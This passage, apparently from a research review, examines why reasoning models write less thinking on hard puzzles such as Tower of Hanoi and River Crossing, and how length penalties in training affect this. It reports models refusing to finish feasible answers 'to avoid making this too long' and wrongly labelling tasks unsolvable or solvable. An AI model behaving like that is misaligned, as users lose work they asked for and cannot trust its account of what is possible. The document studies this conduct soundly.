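| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 163,820 |

The 64,000-token budget that Claude and the DeepSeek models had fits one list of moves for up to 12 disks, or two lists for up to 11. A model that followed the prompt exactly would therefore run out of tokens on 12 disks, the largest puzzle left in Apple's revised study. These figures are rough because Lawsen counted tokens with OpenAI's software, and other developers' models split text differently.

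An earlier version of Lawsen's comment had a much higher token estimate. It assumed that a model writes out the whole list so far after every move, which makes the total grow with the square of the number of moves and puts the limit at six or seven disks. That would have matched the accuracy collapse, but Lawsen corrected the estimate after readers pointed out that models don't write this way. The corrected estimate doesn't match the collapse, because most models collapse before 9 disks and a list for 8 disks takes only about 4% of a 64,000-token budget.

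Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests instead that models misjudge how much they can write and stop too early. This explanation is about how models behave on a test they had room to pass, which departs from the original claim that the test made success impossible.

It's unclear how much weight to give the comment, most of which Claude Opus wrote. The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant it as a joke and that it was full of errors, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduces a post in which Lawsen calls it "obvious satire". Still, Lawsen corrected a formula in response to readers, which suggests that Lawsen took the argument at least somewhat seriously. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the comment's experiments deserve more caution.

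In those experiments, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, where a written list would take about 328,000. Lawsen says there were too few trials for firm statistics. More trials wouldn't help much, though, because the program is a textbook exercise and Apple had already found that models still failed when given the algorithm. Nor does the test explain why thinking tokens fall on the original task, since nobody would expect a long trace before a ten-line program. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) comes closer to testing the length explanation by having a model solve the puzzle in stages.

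### Stopping "to avoid making this too long"

The first direct evidence that models cut long answers short was a few quoted outputs. In one that Lawsen cites, a model leaves its list of moves unfinished, saying that the pattern continues but that it will stop "to avoid making this too long". The output comes from the informal re-run of Apple's Hanoi test in which token use peaked at around 9 to 11 disks. The person who ran it, whose posts are collected in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, attributed the peak to models refusing to write out every step. At those sizes, writing the list once takes 5,110 to 20,470 tokens, or 8% to 32% of a 64,000-token budget.

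Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, prints the start of R1's trace on the 10-disk puzzle. R1 calculates that the solution has 1,023 moves, writes that "generating all those moves manually is impossible", and starts looking for a more systematic method. The full list would take only about a sixth of the token budget, but R1 had no information about the budget because Apple's prompts, which Goedecke reused, don't mention a token limit.

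A handful of outputs can't tell us how common this is. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured it. They gave six models 270 Hanoi problems with up to 12 disks and had a panel of language models search each trace for statements that the task was too much for the model's token limit. They call this "context anxiety". The share of failures that came with such a statement varied enormously:

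| Model | Failures with a statement that the task was too long |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

The two models at the top are the ones whose traces Apple's researchers could read, and both declined the hardest puzzles nearly every time. Many of the Hanoi failures in Apple's study were therefore probably refusals of some kind. The low figure for o4-mini weakens the case for extending this explanation to its predecessor, o3-mini, which had the steepest fall in the Apple study, though the two models may well behave differently.

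Igbinedion and colleagues found that wrong answers with such a statement used more tokens than wrong answers without one, which is the opposite of what the length explanation seems to predict. But this comparison pools all puzzle sizes and all six models. The statements were most common on the largest puzzles, so the runs that contained them may have been longer simply because the puzzles were bigger. Among correct answers, where the model complained about the length but carried on anyway, runs with a statement were about 2,300 tokens (54%) longer after the researchers adjusted for puzzle size and model. The study doesn't report the comparison we need, which is between wrong answers with and without a statement on puzzles of the same size.

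Igbinedion and colleagues think that models quit because they overestimate how many tokens a solution takes. After each run they asked the model how many tokens its output had used. Models that had called the task too long guessed 24% too high on average, and the others guessed 19% too low. An error of this size seems too small to explain why models quit. A model that overestimated the 8-disk list by 24% would expect to write about 3,160 tokens, still far below any of the limits. Because the question came after the run, it also measures the model's estimate of how long its output was, not what the model expected when it decided whether to start.

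Their fine-tuning experiment is more informative. They further trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, on Hanoi traces that reached a correct solution without any remark about length. In one version, they trained only on even numbers of disks and tested on odd ones. On 7 disks, where a full list of moves needs only 1,270 tokens, the rate of statements that the task was too long fell from 63% to 34%. The retrained model also generated much more text before it failed, with wrong answers averaging up to 38,000 tokens.

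This suggests that the habit of calling a task too long shortens traces and that training can weaken the habit, though the model may have partly copied the length of the new training examples, which were complete solutions. The remarks also support the explanation that the model gives up, rather than that it recognises an infeasible task, because a 1,270-token list is feasible in length. The model may still have been unable to solve the puzzle, since accuracy on 7 disks rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%.

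### Apple's reply: early errors and sampling

In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues respond to the objection that models ran out of tokens on Tower of Hanoi by looking at where the first wrong move occurs. With 8 disks, it occurs around move 40 of 255 (around move 50 in another part of the appendix). With 10 disks, it typically occurs within the first 100 or so of 1,023 moves. A model that ran out of tokens would produce a list of correct moves that stops early, but these lists contain a wrong move within a few hundred tokens.

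That shows the failures at these sizes were not caused by truncation. The length of the answer may still have had an effect, because a long list could change how a model approaches the task from the start. The informal re-run found a switch at about 7 disks from working through the moves to stating the algorithm and answering directly, the same switch Chan saw in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A list written that way, without keeping track of where the disks are, could easily go wrong at move 40. Apple's own data fit this reading fairly well, since beyond the collapse the non-reasoning versions of the models sometimes got further into the list before their first mistake than the reasoning versions did.

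The revision also addresses the objection that random errors could make accuracy collapse even if the model understood the puzzle perfectly and thought just as hard as before. Models normally pick each token partly at random (sampling), so a long list has many chances for an error. If every token has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, a 2,550-token list comes out perfect only 8% of the time. At 99.99%, the figure is 77%, and it falls to 36% for the 10,230 tokens of a 10-disk list.

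To test this, Shojaee and colleagues ran R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. R1 collapsed at 8 disks. With ordinary sampling, it had solved 18.2% of attempts at 8 disks and collapsed at 9, so randomness had helped slightly.

The result is weaker than it looks because a model at temperature zero produces nearly the same text every time, so 25 attempts at one puzzle amount to little more than one. Temperature zero also removes only the randomness in picking tokens, so the model still makes a mistake wherever the most probable token is wrong. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives some reason to think that small errors do add up on this puzzle. Models had to write the first moves of a 10-disk solution, with the disks relabelled at random so that they couldn't recite a memorised one. Accuracy dropped as the number of moves grew, roughly as expected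 if small random errors build up steadily.

If that is right, the collapse in accuracy and the fall in thinking tokens may have separate causes on Hanoi. Small errors would make long lists fail, while a tendency to avoid long lists would shorten the traces. Both effects would appear at similar puzzle sizes because they depend on the number of moves. Apple's temperature-zero results can't be used to check this because they cover accuracy but not trace length.

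The same gap limits an October 2025 study by Su, Marques and colleagues, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*. The researchers repeated the Hanoi test with up to 8 disks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3.1 and R1. They set the token budget at 30,000, less than half of Apple's, and accuracy still collapsed although no run reached the budget. They had relied on Lawsen's earlier, quadratic estimate, by which 8 disks would take over 300,000 tokens, so their own result is good evidence that the estimate was wrong.

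Su, Marques and colleagues also tested a version that didn't require one long answer. Claude and DeepSeek V3.1, without their thinking modes, made one move at a time by calling a tool, which blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each legal one. The models did worse than when they wrote the whole list of moves at once, and they often looped through sequences they had already tried. So the need to write a long list in one response can't be the only reason models fail at Hanoi, although making 255 separate moves with a growing history is still a long task. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers don't report how many tokens the models used at each puzzle size, so we can't tell whether the traces got shorter.

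### When the moves leave the thinking

Claude's tendency to state the algorithm and go straight to a solution affects the token count as well as accuracy. Apple's curves include only thinking tokens, so if a model works through the moves in its thinking on small puzzles but lists them only in its answer on larger ones, the curve drops even if the model writes more in total.

In a hypothetical example, a model solving 7 disks spends 60 thinking tokens on each of the 127 moves, then copies the list of moves into its answer. On 10 disks, it spends 500 thinking tokens describing the algorithm and writes the list straight into the answer.

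| | 7 disks | 10 disks |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens | 7,620 | 500 |
| Tokens in the answer | 1,270 | 10,230 |
| Total | 8,890 | 10,730 |

Thinking tokens fall by 93% while total tokens rise by 21%. Part of this fall is a real drop in effort, because the model no longer tracks the disks as it goes. But it would be misleading to call it a 93% cut in effort, since the model also writes a list of moves eight times as long.

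It is unknown how much of Apple's Hanoi curve this explains. Claude, whose thinking tokens fell least, is the only model reported to make the switch in the re-run. Plotting answer length beside thinking length would show whether other models do the same. The explanation fails for the Tents puzzles, because the token counts there included the final answer and o3-mini's total still fell.

### Capped runs that drop out of the average

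The remaining possibility is that the traces never got shorter. Here is an illustration, again with invented numbers, of how that could happen with a budget of 64,000 tokens and 25 runs at each level of difficulty:

| | Easier level | Harder level |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that finish | 20, averaging 30,000 tokens | 10, averaging 20,000 tokens |
| Runs that hit the budget | 5 | 15 |
| Average of finished runs | 30,000 | 20,000 |
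| Average of all runs | 36,800 | 46,400 |

If only finished runs are counted, average thinking length falls by a third on the harder level, because the runs that finish there are the ones that happened to be short. Over all 25 runs, the average rises by about a quarter. Even that is too low, because the capped runs would have continued past 64,000 tokens without the cap.

The paper doesn't give enough information to rule this out for the published curves. The format filter that Shojaee and colleagues applied would have tended to remove capped runs, but they don't say how many runs it removed, or whether they counted the 25 runs per point before or after filtering. Their accuracy figures suggest that the number of runs per point varied. With 25 runs, accuracy can only be a multiple of 4%, yet they report 18.2% for R1 on 8-disk Hanoi and 44.1% on one size of Blocks World. The Hanoi figure would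 fit 4 successes in 22 runs, as if the filter had removed three. The Blocks World figure requires at least 34 runs.

The concern is greatest for o3-mini. OpenAI hides the model's thinking, so the filter could only have checked the answer, and a run that used its whole budget on thinking would have had no answer to check.

The October 2025 study, however, found no capped runs with up to 8 disks, even with a much smaller budget, so dropped runs probably didn't matter much for Claude or R1 at those sizes. This is weak evidence because the study used single runs. If a fifth of attempts at some size exceeded the budget, one run would miss this four times out of five. The study also stops at 8 disks, just short of where the informal re-run found the peak. The scatter in Apple's own results is better evidence, because some failed runs used very large numbers of tokens, so the filter can't have removed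 every long run.

Dropped runs are also less needed to explain the fall in thinking tokens on Tower of Hanoi, because people who read the traces saw models decline to write out the list of moves, which would shorten the traces anyway. The dropped runs are still a gap in the evidence, but they probably don't explain the whole fall.

This gap would be easy to close. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), which tests how many items a model can handle before it miscounts, 16 reasoning configurations ran out of tokens before they gave a wrong answer. The paper treats those 16 scores as lower bounds and reports the results of rerunning the configurations with the cap raised from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens. For trace lengths, an even simpler fix is to report the median over all runs. As long as fewer than half of the runs hit the cap, the median doesn't depend on how long the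 capped runs would have become.

A count of dropped runs would be most useful for Checker Jumping and the Tents puzzles. A list of 120 checker moves takes about 1,200 tokens, and models already fail on versions that need only 24 moves. An answer that short gives a model no reason to refuse to write it out, and moving it out of the thinking would barely lower the thinking-token count. If the fall in thinking tokens on those puzzles is an artefact, capped runs are almost the only remaining explanation.

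## Tower of Hanoi in instalments, and problems with no solution

If models cut their thinking short on Tower of Hanoi because the answer is long, asking for a few moves at a time should help. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for a fixed number of moves per request, each time starting from the position the model had reached, until it solved the puzzle or made a mistake. They ran each size from 3 to 10 disks ten times.

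The instalments worked reasonably well up to seven disks, as The Decoder reported, and failed from eight. Models in Apple's study failed at about the same point when they had to give the whole list of moves at once, so shorter answers seem to have made little difference. Total token use also dropped from eight disks on. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues put this down to early mistakes and "an implicit recognition of task infeasibility".

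### Total tokens and tokens per request

The total token count is hard to interpret because a run ends at its first mistake. Suppose each request covers ten moves and takes 2,000 tokens. A perfect run on 7 disks needs 13 requests, or 26,000 tokens, while a run on 8 disks that goes wrong in the fourth request stops at 8,000. The total falls by 69%, although the model used the same number of tokens per request.

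Stopping at the first mistake isn't quite enough to explain the fall, though. If the model has the same chance *e* of a mistake on every move, whatever the size of the puzzle, the average number of moves it attempts on a puzzle of *M* moves is

(1 − (1 − e)^M) / e

With *e* at 1%, that is 72 moves for 7 disks, 92 for 8 and 100 for 10. Total tokens would therefore level off on larger puzzles. They would fall only if the model made mistakes sooner on those puzzles or wrote less per request.

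Average tokens per request is a better measure of the second possibility, since it doesn't automatically shrink when a run ends early. In the instalment experiment, this average rose with the number of disks while Gemini could still solve the puzzle, then dropped. The paper plots these averages but doesn't list them, and with ten runs at each size, a small drop could be due to chance. If the drop is real, it is interesting because each request required only a few moves, so the answer was short at every size.

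### Is it recognition?

Tokens per request dropped at about the puzzle size where Gemini began to fail. This fits the idea that the model recognises an infeasible task, since it might well then spend fewer tokens on each piece. But at least three other things could produce the same curve.

Early failures change which positions go into the average number of tokens per request. The first move in Tower of Hanoi depends only on whether the number of disks is odd or even. Finding the best move from a position midway through takes a chain of deductions, starting from the largest disk still out of place. If runs on large puzzles end early, their averages mostly cover the easier opening positions, so tokens per request could fall even if the model used the same number of tokens on any given position. Comparing only the first request at each size would avoid this.

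Gemini might also have changed its method. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reused Apple's prompts with minor changes, and those prompts included an instruction to write out complete lists of moves while thinking. On 7 disks, Gemini may have worked out all 127 moves, using about 1,270 tokens, before giving the next few. If it stopped doing that on larger puzzles, tokens per request would fall because the full solution had become too long to write out. Asking for short answers doesn't rule this out, because the full list would have been in the thinking.

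Or Gemini may have made a quick mistake and not noticed it, which would produce a short trace with no sign of doubt.

It is also unclear in what sense the task was infeasible. A 10-disk puzzle has a solution, and each instalment fits easily within the token budget. Gemini could not make hundreds of moves without an error, so to recognise the task as infeasible, it would have had to predict its own mistakes. An experimenter could test for that by asking the model to estimate its chance of success before each request, or by searching the traces for doubts. The paper reports neither test, and infers that Gemini recognised the task as infeasible from the same token counts that this recognition is supposed to explain.

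In a second experiment in the paper, two copies of the model took turns proposing the next few moves, with a shared record of the moves so far. They did worse than the single model and struggled from 4 disks, but their token use stayed high and even rose as the puzzles got harder. In most runs they made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the two copies believed the puzzle was solvable.

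They explain a fall in tokens by saying the model has recognised failure, and a high count by saying it expects success. Because they apply both explanations to the same model and puzzles, no token count could contradict the theory. A simpler explanation is that an illegal move ends a run, while a loop of legal moves can continue for a long time. Su, Marques and colleagues saw similar loops in their Hanoi test, where a tool blocked illegal moves.

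### Six pairs and a boat for three

The original version of Apple's study accidentally included unsolvable puzzles, for which giving up was the right response. In River Crossing, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Under this rule, six or more actor-agent pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three people.

If there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so everyone is in pairs. The boat can't carry six agents at once, so any solution must pass through such positions. The first time this happens, the boat has brought over at most three agents, so there are at most three pairs on the far bank.

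Someone then has to bring the boat back. If one agent returns alone, that agent's actor is left with other agents, which breaks the rule. All the agents on the far bank could return, but that only undoes the progress. So a pair has to return, leaving at most two pairs across. The next trip can take only one pair, since two pairs need four seats and a single extra passenger would split up a pair. The far bank then has at most three pairs again, and the cycle repeats.

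The only way out of this loop is to take all the remaining agents across in one trip. With two of the *N* pairs already across, *N* − 2 agents remain, and they fit in three seats only if *N* is 5 or less. The puzzle can therefore be solved with five pairs but not with six.

A boat that holds four people removes the limit on the number of pairs. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, so each round trip gets one more pair across.

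Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, proves the same result by working out which positions can be reached from the start. The original puzzle, about jealous husbands, is about 1,200 years old, and Luca Pacioli had noted by the early 1500s that four or five couples need a boat that holds three. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) separately confirmed the limit and found that a boat that holds four works for every number of pairs tested, up to ten.

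Lawsen made this error a central criticism of Apple's study, and wrote that models had scored zero "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems". The comment includes no River Crossing outputs to support this. A model would have scored zero whether it recognised the puzzle as unsolvable or submitted an illegal list of moves.

In their reply, Shojaee and colleagues say that the best boat size changes to four from six pairs on, which makes the puzzle less suitable for testing planning. They don't say outright that these puzzles had no solution, but argue that removing them leaves the main finding intact, because models mostly fail from three pairs onwards, and three pairs can be solved in 11 moves. That is a fair defence of the accuracy result, since the three-pair puzzle is certainly solvable, and Efimova counts 486 different shortest solutions. But the reply doesn't address thinking tokens,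 and a short trace on the unsolvable puzzles could have been a sign of good judgement.

### River Crossing puzzles that do have solutions

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested River Crossing, using only solvable puzzles. They gave Gemini between 2 and 100 pairs, with boats for two, three or four people, and ran each combination ten times. Gemini used the most tokens on four and five pairs with a boat for three, and its success rate was lowest with five pairs. It reliably solved 100 pairs with a boat for four without much thinking, although the solution takes 197 crossings if two pairs go over and one comes back each time.

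The result makes sense given how the puzzle works. The 100-pair solution repeats one simple routine, while five pairs in a boat for three have almost no room for error. (The paper's own explanation goes wrong here. It describes puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three as having a broader range of solutions, although by the paper's own criterion they have none.)

Gemini therefore wrote the most on the puzzle it found hardest, the opposite of what happened on large Hanoi puzzles. It may have recognised the five-pair puzzle as solvable and kept trying, or it may write a lot whenever it has to search through many possible moves, whether or not a solution exists. The result fits both explanations equally well. The 100-pair result also shows that Gemini doesn't always avoid long answers, since 197 crossings is not far short of the 255 moves for 8 disks.

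The most useful comparison would be between five and six pairs with the same three-person boat. Both puzzles are hard, but only the five-pair one has a solution. If recognising that a puzzle is unsolvable shortens traces, token use should drop sharply at six pairs, and the short traces should conclude that the puzzle has no solution. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues stopped at five pairs with this boat to exclude unsolvable puzzles.

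### Longer traces when a question can't be answered

Researchers have made this kind of comparison with mathematics questions. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, took 582 school-level word problems and deleted one of the numbers needed to solve each one. They compared responses to the original and defective versions, counting both the thinking and the final answer:

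| Model | Tokens, original question | Tokens, number missing | Declined to answer when a number was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |

All three reasoning models wrote more than twice as much on the defective questions, the opposite of what we would expect if recognising an infeasible task shortened traces. The increase was largest in o3-mini, the model whose token use fell most steeply in Apple's study and the only one whose token use fell on Tents. When the researchers removed a premise from 58 harder competition problems, R1's average response rose from 3,200 tokens to 7,268 and o3-mini's from 1,553 to 3,772.

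The models apparently noticed the problem but kept writing. Fan and colleagues split the traces into steps and had GPT-4o judge whether each step expressed doubt that the question could be answered. R1 expressed such doubt in 95.5% of its traces on the defective word problems, on average at the second step, but declined to answer only 16.5% of the questions. It spent much of the extra text guessing what the question might have meant. It used the word "alternatively" about 17 times per response, compared with fewer than two for the original questions.

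This is the best evidence against a simple version of the recognition explanation. R1 seems to have recognised early that something was wrong and written more as a result. The suspicion rates cover only the defective questions, so some of this doubt may be routine hedging that the judge would also find in other traces. The traces still got longer, even if the true rate is much lower.

The result doesn't fully apply to large puzzles. When a question is missing a number, a model can try different guesses about what the question meant. A 10-disk Hanoi puzzle is clear, and the only difficulty is carrying out the solution. A model might therefore write more when it is confused but less when the solution requires a huge amount of work.

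How long a model writes on unanswerable questions also depends on its training data. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on just 50 of R1's responses, all to formulas with undefined variables, which have no answer. The fine-tuned model picked up R1's tendency to keep writing. It wrote longer responses to both normal and defective word problems, and declined fewer of the defective ones.

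### How often newer models notice that there is no solution

Later studies have tested newer models on solvable and unsolvable versions of the same kinds of problem. They mainly measure answers rather than how long the models think, but they can show whether models recognise unsolvable problems often enough to explain the fall in thinking tokens.

In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a set of logic puzzles and competition mathematics problems, about half of which have no solution. In some mazes, for example, they blocked a square that every route had to pass through. They made the unsolvable mathematics problems by adding contradictions to real problems.

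| Model | All problems: solvable ones solved | All problems: unsolvable ones identified | Mathematics: solvable ones solved | Mathematics: unsolvable ones identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.0% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88.4% | 84.4% | 85.0% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 45.9% | 66.6% | 61.7% | 42.5% |

The models were often good at identifying unsolvable puzzles, but they recognized unsolvable mathematics problems much less often. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all the sound problems but missed almost four in five contradictions. It may have memorized some of the original problems and answered those instead.

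A model can also have a high detection rate without working out that the problems have no solution. One of the puzzles asks for a route that visits every point in a network exactly once and returns to the start. GPT-5.1 at low effort found a route in only 8.3% of the networks that had one, but correctly labelled 82% of the networks without one as unsolvable. A model would get scores like these if it gave up and answered "unsolvable" whenever it didn't quickly find a route. To tell whether GPT-5.1 was giving up or recognising that no route existed, we would need to know how often it called solvable networks unsolvable.

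Models can also make the opposite mistake and call an unsolvable problem solvable. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested whether 12 models, including GPT-5, could tell if a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes the whole formula true. Many models had good overall scores mainly because they tended to say yes to everything. The researchers therefore paired nearly identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and gave credit only for getting both right. Even the leading models did worse as the number of variables grew.

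*The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) looked at how such mistakes happen in Llama and OLMo models, which are weaker than current reasoning models. When these models failed on a formula with no solution, they nearly always claimed that one existed, and rarely declined to answer or ran out of time. Llama3-70B made this false claim in 80% of its completed responses to these formulas. In traces that ended this way, the models searched less for contradictions and did more checking of particular assignments. This seems to fit better with the explanation that models wrongly believe they have finished.

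Recognition was even rarer in planning tasks. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that systems built on language models recognized that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9%. Many of those 32 involved one very obvious case, in which a robot had no gripper that could pick up a ball. The systems called a solvable task impossible just once in 1,440 attempts.

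Some of those systems carried out their plans one action at a time. When they missed that a task was impossible, about nine in ten attempts ended because they tried an action the rules didn't allow. The instalment version of Hanoi could end the same way. An attempt that stops at an illegal action may be short, and someone who saw only its token count could easily think the system had recognised that it couldn't succeed.

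Training can change how often models say that a problem has no solution. The standard reward described earlier gives a model nothing for saying so if every training problem has an answer. Peng and colleagues added unsolvable problems and gave a reward of 1 for identifying them, with a penalty of 0.5 for calling a solvable problem unsolvable. They also let the model say that a problem was beyond its abilities, which earned a reward proportional to

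τ − β

where β is the share of the model's attempts at that problem that were correct and τ is a target success rate. Admitting defeat therefore pays off only on problems where the model's success rate is below the target. Peng and colleagues raised the target towards 100% during training, so the model could eventually earn something for admitting defeat even on problems it usually solved. After this training, the small model Qwen3-4B identified 87.5% of unsolvable problems, up from 38.8%, and also solved more of the solvable ones.

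The details of the reward mattered a great deal. When Peng and colleagues penalised false claims of unsolvability but left out the unsolvable problems, Qwen3-1.7B, an even smaller model, had a detection rate of 4.2%, compared with 68.8% without the penalty. A model's failure to say whether a problem is solvable may therefore reflect what training rewarded rather than whether the model detected anything wrong.

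These trained models could also be used to test the recognition explanation directly. If recognising that a task is infeasible makes a model stop early, the version that identifies 87.5% of unsolvable problems should write much less on them than the original model does, but about as much as the original on equally hard solvable problems.

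## What length penalties teach a model about problems it cannot solve

Peng and colleagues changed how often small models called a problem unsolvable by changing the training reward. Including length in the reward can also change how long a model keeps trying. But such a reward can directly make a model write less on problems it cannot solve only if it has an effect when every attempt fails, and several published length rewards have no effect in that case.

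### How GRPO scores a group of attempts

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against the others in its group. Much of the published work on shortening traces also uses GRPO. It gives every token in a response the same score, so it doesn't separate good steps from bad ones. It also limits how much a single update can change a token's probability. Many versions include a KL term, a penalty that grows as the model drifts from an earlier version of itself.

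Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and *k* of the *N* responses are right. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, show that the scores are then

right answers: √((N − k)/k)

wrong answers: −√(k/(N − k))

If one answer in 16 is right, it scores +3.87 and the others score −0.26 each. If eight are right, the right answers score +1 each and the wrong ones −1. If none are right, every score is zero.

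That changes when the reward for a wrong answer depends on its length. If two wrong answers are 9,000 and 10,000 tokens long and the penalty is 0.03 per thousand tokens, their rewards are −0.27 and −0.30, and their scores are +1 and −1. A penalty a thousand times smaller gives the same scores, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives this for groups of two.

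A tiny length penalty would hardly matter in a group with both right and wrong answers, because the difference between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1 is so much larger. But on problems the model never solves, every answer gets 0 for correctness, so the penalty would determine the whole update. A developer could therefore add a penalty that looks negligible and still teach the model to write less on the hardest problems.

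### The length reward in Kimi k1.5

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published one of the best-known length rewards in its technical report *Kimi k1.5* (2025). For each response, the program calculates

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

where "shortest" and "longest" are the lengths of the shortest and longest responses to the same problem. A right answer gets λ, which runs from +0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer gets λ only if it is negative, and otherwise gets 0. So a wrong answer never earns a bonus for being short, but it can lose reward for being long. Moonshot multiplied this length reward by a weight and added it to the reward for correctness.

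Here is how the rule treats a group of four wrong answers, leaving out the weight:

| Length in tokens | λ | Length reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.125 |
| 4,000 | 0.25 | 0 | +0.125 |
| 5,000 | 0.125 | 0 | +0.125 |
| 10,000 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.375 |

Only the longest answer loses reward, so the update makes it less probable and the other three more probable, although all four are equally wrong. The rule penalizes every wrong answer above the midpoint between the shortest and longest lengths, which is 6,000 tokens here. If the third answer had 8,000 tokens, it would get −0.25.

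The rule also has no lower limit. It compares responses only with each other, so it would treat wrong answers of 200, 400, 500 and 1,000 tokens in the same way. A model that kept failing at a problem could be pushed to shorten its attempts however short they already were.

Moonshot's training method subtracts the group average but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small weight keeps the penalty small. But Moonshot sampled problems more often when the model's success rate on them was low, which would have made groups of wrong answers more common. The team also trained without the length reward at first, because early tests suggested that it could slow learning.

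Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, found that it matters when the length penalty is introduced. When they trained a model on logic puzzles with a Kimi-style reward from the start, its responses quickly became very short and its accuracy became unstable or fell. When they added the reward only after ordinary training, the average response shrank from 2,632 tokens to 763, and average accuracy rose from 79% to 82%. On the largest puzzles, accuracy rose from 70% to 76%. A penalty on long failures therefore need not make a model worse at the hardest puzzles in a test, but this model could already solve most of them.

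Some researchers explicitly aim to teach models to give up early on hopeless problems. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) penalises the length of wrong answers so that models won't waste tokens on problems they are too small to solve.

### Rewards that go easier on failed attempts

The simplest way to avoid this pressure is to penalise length only in right answers. In a form that Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tested, a right answer earns

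1 − α·f(length)

and a wrong one earns 0. The function *f* rises from 0 to 1 as a response gets longer compared with the other right answers to the same problem, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A group of wrong answers then gets no signal, as it does when only correctness counts. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a penalty of this kind in the training of a small model.

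Penalising length only in right answers may even shorten responses more than penalising it in all answers. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared a length reward on right answers with one on all answers, using the same small model. The reward on right answers led to higher accuracy and shorter responses. According to a survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the method AutoThink goes further and rewards wrong answers more when they are longer.

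Another option is to scale the penalty by how often the model solves the problem. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, call their version the adaptive length penalty (ALP). The reward is

correctness − β × length × max(solve rate, 1/K)

where *K* is the number of attempts and β sets the overall strength. With 16 attempts, an extra token on a problem the model never solves costs a sixteenth of what it costs on one it always solves.

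Scaling the penalty by the solve rate protects problems that the model solves occasionally, but may not protect those it never solves. Xiang and colleagues trained with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. In a group with no right answers, this division cancels any constant factor on the penalty, including their factor of a sixteenth. *PACE* (2026) also scales its penalty by the solve rate, with the stated aim of protecting complex tasks.

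Instead of a gradual penalty, developers can give zero reward to any response over a fixed length. If every attempt at a problem fails, they all get zero, whether they finished or hit the limit, so there is again no training signal. But a strict limit makes many more problems look unsolvable. In *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), about half the problems early in training earned no reward on any of 16 attempts, mainly because every response was over the limit.

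*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a slightly different rule, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a response that is too long. If eight of 16 attempts end in a wrong answer and eight run over, GRPO's standard formula scores the wrong answers +1 and the others −1, so training reinforces giving a wrong answer. This could encourage the short, confident failures we would expect if models wrongly believe they have finished. However, it only rewards finishing before the limit, so it doesn't by itself explain why a model would stop with most of its budget left.

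### When stopping early pays

In a simple model, a per-token penalty can make the best trace length rise and then fall as problems get harder. The model is this reference's own illustration and doesn't come from any of the studies.

Suppose the chance of having solved a problem after *L* tokens is

1 − exp(−L/d)

where *d* measures difficulty. After *d* tokens, the chance of success is 63%. If a solution is worth *R* and every token costs *c*, the expected payoff is

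R(1 − exp(−L/d)) − cL

Each additional token adds less to the chance of success than the one before. The payoff is greatest where the gain from one more token equals its cost, which gives

best length = d·ln(R/(c·d))

Once *d* reaches *R*/*c*, even the first token costs more than it is worth, and the best length is zero.

The table uses *R* = 1 and *c* = 1/100,000. In the last two columns, the length penalty applies only to right answers, which changes the payoff to (1 − exp(−L/d))(R − cL).

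| Difficulty *d* | Best length, all answers pay | Success | Best length, only right answers pay | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 32,200 | 80% | 30,100 | 78% |
| 36,800 | 36,800 | 63% | 36,800 | 63% |
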